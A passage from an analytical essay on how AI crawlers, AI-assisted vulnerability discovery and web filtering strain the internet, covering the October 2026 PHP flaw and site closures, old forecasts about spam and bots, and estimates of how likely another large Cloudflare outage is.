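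If maintainers kept fixing about 40 a month, the 4,866 reports would take them ten years. That is probably an overestimate, because some reports will turn out to be wrong and the list may show fixes late. But if checking each report takes three people an hour each, as curl's experience suggests, checking alone would take about 14,600 hours, or seven years of full-time work for one person.

The accuracy of the reports is disputed. VulnCheck doubted Anthropic's figure of 91.4% because the list contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. A duplicate may be a real flaw that someone else reported first, but it still takes up maintainers' time. VulnCheck also pointed to curl, where five reported findings turned out to be one real vulnerability, one harmless bug and three false alarms.

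The maintainers would be no safer if defenders stopped looking for flaws, because criminals can search the same code and don't have to report what they find. Finding flaws with AI helps most when the finder also checks them, removes duplicates and supplies a tested fix, so that a volunteer only has to review the fix.

### October 2026: sites that closed themselves

PHP is the programming language behind WordPress, Wikipedia and, by common estimates, about 70% of websites. In 2026, researchers at the security companies Calif and Wiz used AI tools to find two critical flaws in it that could let an attacker take over a server without logging in. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) quotes Wiz, which wrote that the underlying flaws were decades old, but that an attack required a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve",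 and that AI had made this much easier.

Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that PHP's small team of maintainers already knew about the bug in 2024. Nobody then had a working attack to show how serious it was, which may help explain why the overstretched team left it alone.

The researchers and the PHP team planned to announce the flaws and release the fixes together later in October. *PHP2Shell漏洞風暴 BBC多個節目網頁暫時下線* (Alion, 2026) reports that word leaked on social media on 20 October, so the team brought the release forward to the next day. Any published fix also helps attackers, because they can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new, and AI can speed up that comparison. Site owners feared that they would not have the update installed before criminals had a working attack.

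Many operators closed their sites. On 22 October, Britain had 32 government services offline and four partly unavailable, mainly as a precaution, according to Xinhua's *32 British gov't services offline amid PHP security threat* (2026). Finland also took government services offline, and France's interior ministry closed all its websites for maintenance. The Wikimedia Foundation shut down several systems until it could repair them safely, and some readers couldn't open parts of Wikipedia (Alion's *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取*). TechRadar's *PHP security crisis* also lists the Internet Archive among the affected sites.

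The BBC's pages for programmes such as *Doctor Who* also became unreachable. At first BBC reporters couldn't confirm that PHP was the reason, but by the next day *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* (McElroy, 2026) listed the broadcaster among those protecting their services. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) also lists the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation among the organisations that limited access.

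The mass break-ins that people feared hadn't happened by 26 October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A Dutch research group had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses. The busiest hour had about 5,100 attempts, or fewer than two a second, which is tiny compared with an AI crawler's traffic. Adel Karimi of Perplexity confirmed 35 successful attacks, all on decoy servers whose setup favoured the attacker.

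Some early warnings had gone further. Amazon's cloud company said attackers were widely exploiting the flaws and had tried to do so before the announcement. The security company Palo Alto Networks linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP, but withdrew the statement two days later. Attempts are easy to count within hours, but it takes longer to learn whether any succeeded. Owners had to decide before anyone knew.

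Irei asks whether the response was an overreaction. Closing a site for a few hours can be a good choice even if nothing happens. If the online shop from the earlier example needs six hours to install the update, it should close when the chance of a break-in during that time is above 6%. A council that loses little by closing its website for an afternoon should close it even when the chance is much lower. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave roughly this advice. It told organisations to install the update first, use temporary protections if they couldn't, and consider going offline only if those would fail or take too long.

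Those protections included filters. Cloudflare introduced rules against the attack at 3:02 UTC on 21 October, which partly protected the sites behind it while their owners updated.

The precautions may have prevented many break-ins, so the quiet week doesn't prove they were unnecessary. It also doesn't show that the attack was hard to carry out on ordinary servers. The security company Trail of Bits had built a version that its chief executive said worked on standard setups under normal load. The company kept it private, but a criminal with the same tool could have done serious damage to the sites that had neither updated nor closed.

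## Which failures should be expected next?

People who predict how these contests will go usually get the timing wrong, and sometimes the direction as well.

### Old forecasts and what happened

In January 2004 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told a group at the World Economic Forum, "Two years from now, spam will be solved." CBS News' *Gates* lists three remedies he had in mind. A sender might have to solve a puzzle that only a person could do, or the sender's computer might have to do a calculation that would take too much computing power for anyone mailing millions of people. Gates preferred a payment that recipients could collect if a stranger's message turned out to be spam.

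Spam was then about 60% of email, up from 58% a month earlier, according to Datamation. When the two years in Gates's prediction were up, a security executive told CRN, in *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target*, that any internet user could see Gates had been wrong by opening an inbox. Cluley noted in *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong* that Microsoft later put spam at 97% of all email.

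Gates's prediction looks better when judged by a Microsoft spokesman's more modest promise that spam would become "almost an afterthought". That more or less came true for Gmail's users, since hardly any of the Storm botnet's messages reached them by 2008. Gates's remedies had little to do with it. No large mail provider makes strangers pay or solve puzzles. All three of his ideas are instead used against web bots, in the form of CAPTCHAs, Anubis and Cloudflare's charge for each page crawled.

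In March 2026 Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, predicted that bots would overtake people online by 2027. IBM reports that he announced in June that they already had, though by Cloudflare's own counts bots were ahead in 2025. Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare CEO* and the OECD's *Cloudflare CEO Predicts AI Bots Will Surpass Human Web Traffic by 2027* (2026) describe the forecast as being about AI bots alone. Interpreted that way, it was still far from coming true in August 2026, when AI bots made 5.7% of page requests and people made 38.1%.

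| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Gates, 2004: spam solved within two years | Spam's share of email rose, though inboxes later improved |
| Laurie and Clayton, 2004: requiring a puzzle for every email won't work | No large mail provider requires one |
| Anderson and colleagues, 2012: spam will drive people to Google and Microsoft | Google now sets terms for everyone who sends it bulk mail |
| Prince, March 2026: bots overtake people by 2027 | Already true, or far off, depending on which bots count |
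| Many site owners, October 2026: mass break-ins through PHP | None reported in the first few days |

Gates was too hopeful, Prince expected change to come more slowly than it did, and the site owners were too fearful, at least in the short run. But they all put a date on something that depended on other people's choices. Gates partly acknowledged this problem in the same talk when he wished that virus writers would "just do the same stuff they did last year".

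The two correct forecasts were based on what each side stood to gain or lose. They also gave no date, which makes a forecast much easier to get right. Five cases are too few to prove anything, and wrong forecasts that became famous are easier to find than correct ones that drew little attention.

Published models of these contests don't predict when failures will happen either. Kunreuther and Heal modeled why a group of firms may all neglect protection, and Isaacs and colleagues used queueing models to show when an example service could get stuck in an overload. None of these models gives the chance that a particular network will fail next year.

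### A thousand bots for every person?

Prince has since made a bolder forecast that automated traffic could reach 1,000 times human traffic within five years, according to *Beware the Bots*, a CircleID column by Doug Dawson, a consultant to small internet providers.

In late August 2026, bots made about 1.6 page requests on Cloudflare's network for every request by a person. That ratio would have to grow 3.6-fold every year to reach 1,000 in five years. It has grown about 1.2-fold a year when measured from the 2025 average, which would lead to about four bot requests per human request in 2031. When measured from early December 2025, when people's share was unusually high, it has grown about 1.65-fold a year, which would lead to 20 bot requests per human request.

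Growth rates in the news can make Prince's forecast seem closer to coming true than it is. Hale (2026) reports in *AI traffic is fundamentally changing how the Internet operates* that AI traffic is growing 6.5 times as fast as human traffic. If human traffic grows by 3.1% a year, as HUMAN Security found for 2025, AI traffic grows by only about 20% a year.

AI agents could still break the trend. Osmonbekov cites an estimate by PitchBook, a financial research firm, that agents do only about 1% of the roughly $20 trillion of work that people could plausibly hand to them. If agents took on all of it, and every kind of AI bot made 100 times as many page requests as in August 2026 while other traffic stayed the same, bots would make about 16 requests for each human one. That would overwhelm many sites, but the ratio would still be far below 1,000 to one.

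Dawson worries about what such growth would do to small internet providers, which size their links by measuring the busiest hour. A burst of bot traffic can arrive at any hour without warning. Lumen, a large network company, has begun to charge bot networks for the traffic they send instead of for capacity. Most small providers can't do the same because they don't know which of their traffic comes from bots.

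The column probably overstates the present problem. It says that bots already account for nearly two thirds of the traffic on providers' networks, but that appears to be Cloudflare's figure for bots' share of page requests, which is a poor measure of how much data the links carry. Dawson acknowledges that bots have had little effect so far on the "last mile", the lines that run to people's homes.

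Most crawlers run in data centres and fetch pages from other data centres, so their traffic does not use those lines, but traffic from hijacked devices and residential proxies does. Infected television boxes in customers' homes are therefore a greater threat to a small provider than the growth of ChatGPT.

### Six failures and the evidence for them

| Failure | How it happens | Nearest precedent | Sign to watch | Evidence |
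|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small sites slow down or close | Crawlers request pages that no cache holds | PatronView, 2026 | Owners who blame bots when they close a site | Strong for slowdowns, weak for closures |
| A filter fault takes down many sites | A bad update reaches every server | Cloudflare, November 2025 | Updates that skip a gradual release | Strong that it happens, weak on how often |
| Filters block large numbers of people | A rule misreads ordinary traffic | Cloudflare's firewall, September 2025 | Complaints from people who share an address | Strong for short episodes, weak for long ones |
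| Public sites require a login | Owners can limit accounts more easily than addresses | The proposed split of Haskell's code site | Fewer popular pages open to anonymous readers | Scattered cases |
| Several protectors fail together | They use the same data, model or supplier | SpamCop, 2021 | Rival filters built on one AI model | Good for shared data, none yet for shared models |
| Maintainers give up | Reports arrive faster than volunteers can check them | The end of curl's rewards, 2026 | Projects that stop accepting reports | Strong for overload, weak for departures |

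Small sites are already slowing down, and nothing suggests this will stop. Closures are harder to forecast because they depend on the owner's money and patience. They are also hard to count because an owner who gives up may never say why.

Filters regularly block legitimate traffic on a small scale. IsDown's *Outage in Cloudflare* (2025) reports that after a firewall upgrade in September 2025, Cloudflare's software treated uploaded data as text typed into a form, so rules against attacks matched harmless uploads. On another occasion, Cloudflare had to disable a rule written for a flaw in the program Apache Camel because the rule was causing false positives.

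On 29 October 2026, a rate limit blocked some of Cloudflare's own customers from the page where they manage their sites. The problem lasted an hour and 39 minutes and affected them because they shared an IP address with other people, according to Pingoru's *Cloudflare Outage History* (2026). Some shared an address because they used another Cloudflare product, which routes a company's staff to the internet through common addresses.

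These episodes ended quickly because somebody noticed them. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of readers, mostly in countries where many people share each IP address, could run for years because the site's owner would see only a slight dip in visitors. This kind of prolonged, unnoticed exclusion seems more likely than filters locking out millions of people on a single day.

More emergency changes to filters are also likely as AI finds software flaws faster. Cloudflare publishes its emergency firewall rules, so outsiders can count them. One rule, in Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2026) of 14 October, covered a flaw in Citrix network equipment and blocked matching requests from the start. Releasebot's *Application Security Updates & Release Notes* (2026) shows that on 18 November Cloudflare released six rules against a flaw called Java4Shell, but set them to record matches without blocking them,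 to limit false positives.

A filter rule that only logs requests can't wrongly block anyone, but it doesn't stop attacks until somebody sets it to block them. It can still overload the servers, as one did in 2019.

Website owners have a financial reason to require logins as well as a technical one. IBM's Rynne Whitnah notes that advertising pays for much online news and that advertisers gain little from showing adverts to an agent. Whitnah expects more content made for human readers to move behind paywalls. A login wall would reduce a site's load but would also remove its pages from search engines and archives.

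Defences fail together when they rely on the same information, as the mail filters that used SpamCop did in 2021. TechRadar describes a similar failure that affected German websites in the second quarter of 2026. It involved DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's directory so that lookup servers can reject forged answers. The signatures for names ending in .de stopped matching the published keys, and lookup servers around the world rejected all of them. The servers belonged to many unrelated organisations and were all working correctly. Queries for .de names rose during the failure, presumably because people and programs kept retrying.

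A company that protects websites can also depend on a supplier its customers have never heard of. CyberInsider describes an outage in which an outside company's service failed and took down a Cloudflare storage system. Cloudflare's Turnstile bot test and several other products also failed.

No publicly known failure has yet involved a shared AI model, but sharing one could let many more attacks through. Three mail filters that each miss 10% of attacks independently would together miss only one in 1,000, but if they use the same model and make the same mistakes, they would miss one in ten. A company that buys a second filter built on the same model may therefore get very little extra protection.

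Overwork can spread among maintainers much as retries spread an overload. Five volunteers who share 40 hours of checking a week do eight hours each. If one leaves, the others do ten, which gives each of them more reason to leave. Several projects are clearly overstretched, but the number of people who have left because of it is much less certain.

### How likely is another large Cloudflare outage?

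Filter changes caused large Cloudflare outages on 2 July 2019, 18 November 2025 and 5 December 2025. Three in the 7.4 years to December 2026 is a rate of 0.40 a year. If such outages arrive at random at a steady rate r, the chance of at least one in the next year is

1 − e^(−r)

With r at 0.40, that is 33%, or one in three.

The estimate assumes that 2026 had none, which seems right. The post-mortems Cloudflare had published by mid-August include a routing mistake in Miami and a change to its public DNS service that broke some lookups, but no filter outage. Tuber and Trumic traced February's failure to the management of customers' addresses. APIStatus.watch's *Cloudflare outage on Oct 23, 2026* (2026) records nearly three hours of trouble in North America that began at a company that supplies Cloudflare's connections. These records have gaps, but a worldwide failure would have been hard to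 miss.

The rate depends heavily on what counts as "large". Pingoru counted 101 Cloudflare incidents in October 2026, and at least one was open 69% of the time. The incidents from the last days of the month were mostly confined to one product or region, and few people other than Cloudflare's customers would have heard of them.

Even with an agreed definition, three events are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The usual 95% range is 0.08 to 1.2 events a year, so the chance of an outage within a year could be anywhere from 8% to 69%.

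The outages also don't look random. At a rate of 0.40 a year, one outage would follow another within 17 days only about 2% of the time, but the two in 2025 were 17 days apart. Both involved settings that Cloudflare could send to its whole network within seconds, so it may be fairer to treat them as one episode. The period is also a problem because it starts on the day of an outage, which guarantees at least one event. The table corrects for these points one at a time.

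| Assumption | Outages a year | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate outages | 0.40 | 33% |
| The two in 2025 count as one | 0.27 | 24% |
| The 2019 outage doesn't count either | 0.13 | 13% |
| Repairs have also halved the rate | 0.07 | 7% |

How much the repairs have helped is mostly a matter of judgement. Cloudflare now releases settings gradually and has AI reviewers check every code change against a rulebook for its engineers. One rule bans the programming shortcut that crashed the servers in November 2025. Cloudflare says the rulebook would have stopped the faulty code behind both of that year's outages before release. That is believable, but the next outage will probably have a different cause, just as the 2019 outage came from a slow search pattern.

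The year without an outage since December 2025 is only weak evidence that the repairs worked. Such a year would happen 67% of the time at the old rate, and 96% of the time if the repairs had removed nine tenths of the risk. Someone who initially thought those two possibilities equally likely should now give the second a 59% chance.

An estimate of 5% to 25% for the coming year therefore seems easier to defend than one in three. The chance of a wide failure at at least one company is higher. Including the CrowdStrike and Azure failures of 2024, there were five in the same period, which gives about 49% a year before adjusting for clustering or repairs.

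### The case against alarm

Bots and filters don't cause most of the failures that cut whole regions off the internet. Cloudflare's *What Took the Internet Offline in Q3 2026* (2026) examines disruptions from power failures, natural disasters and government shutdowns. A review of whole networks would miss a slow museum website or a reader wrongly blocked by a filter. Failures at the big protection companies are uncommon. Axios (2025) wrote during the November outage that such services "don't go down all that often".

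The largest defences have spare capacity. Cloudflare's total capacity is about 16 times the largest attack on record. That record grew about 50-fold between 2016 and late 2025, or by a little over half each year. At that pace, attackers would need more than six years to match Cloudflare's current capacity, and Cloudflare will presumably add more. The record grew much faster within 2025, rising about fivefold between May and the end of the year. If that pace resumed, attackers would match Cloudflare's current capacity in roughly a year, but the record has not been broken since 2025.

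Email went through a similar contest, and most people still use it happily. Websites could also still cut plenty of waste. Owners can serve more pages from caches, and AI services could check whether a page has changed before downloading it again.

Some companies already give agents a separate programming interface. Osmonbekov reports that agents make 70% of certain data requests to the interface of Stripe, a payments company, and that about a quarter of developers now design such interfaces mainly for agents. A company can identify, limit and charge agents that use its interface, and it doesn't have to build them a page designed for people. More than half of those developers still worry about agents that get in without permission. A volunteer-run site may have nobody to build such an interface.

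AI developers need a working web too, because their products can't use a page that won't load, but each developer has little incentive to crawl less on its own. If ten companies crawl a site equally and one of them halves its crawling, the site's load from crawlers falls by only 5%, while that company takes on all the disadvantages of crawling less. Developers would certainly notice if Wikipedia went down but might never notice the loss of a local history site, so their self-interest protects the sites that already have the most help.

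### What past resilience cost

Most people have kept their service in email, DDoS defence and web filtering, but fewer companies now control it. Bandara and colleagues put Cloudflare's share of global internet traffic at more than 16%. TechRadar interprets the German failure and others in Cloudflare's review of that quarter as "a fairly consistent argument about concentration".

Whether sites should share a defence depends on how much worse it is for them to fail together. Suppose 1,000 sites defend themselves and each is down for ten hours a year, at different times. If one company protects them all, each is down for one hour a year, at the same time. The shared defence is better unless an hour of joint failure does more than ten times as much harm per site as an hour alone. For most shops it doesn't, because customers come back later. It might for a hospital whose records, phones and backup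 system all depend on the same company.

Concentration also gives attackers a more attractive target. After Cloudflare's December 2025 outage, Jake Moore of the security company ESET told Computer Weekly that such failures may offer new opportunities to people who want to cause mass disruption. Each outage reveals how much depends on a single company, and sometimes which part of its network broke. So far, though, mistakes by Cloudflare's staff have done more damage to its network than any attacker.

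If the past is a guide, cheaper AI attacks will push more small sites towards the large protection providers. Failures will then become less frequent, but each will affect more people. Open standards that let any site recognise honest agents could counter this by helping small sites defend themselves. If the share of websites behind the largest providers falls and small sites' downtime doesn't rise, that would be good evidence that this forecast is wrong.
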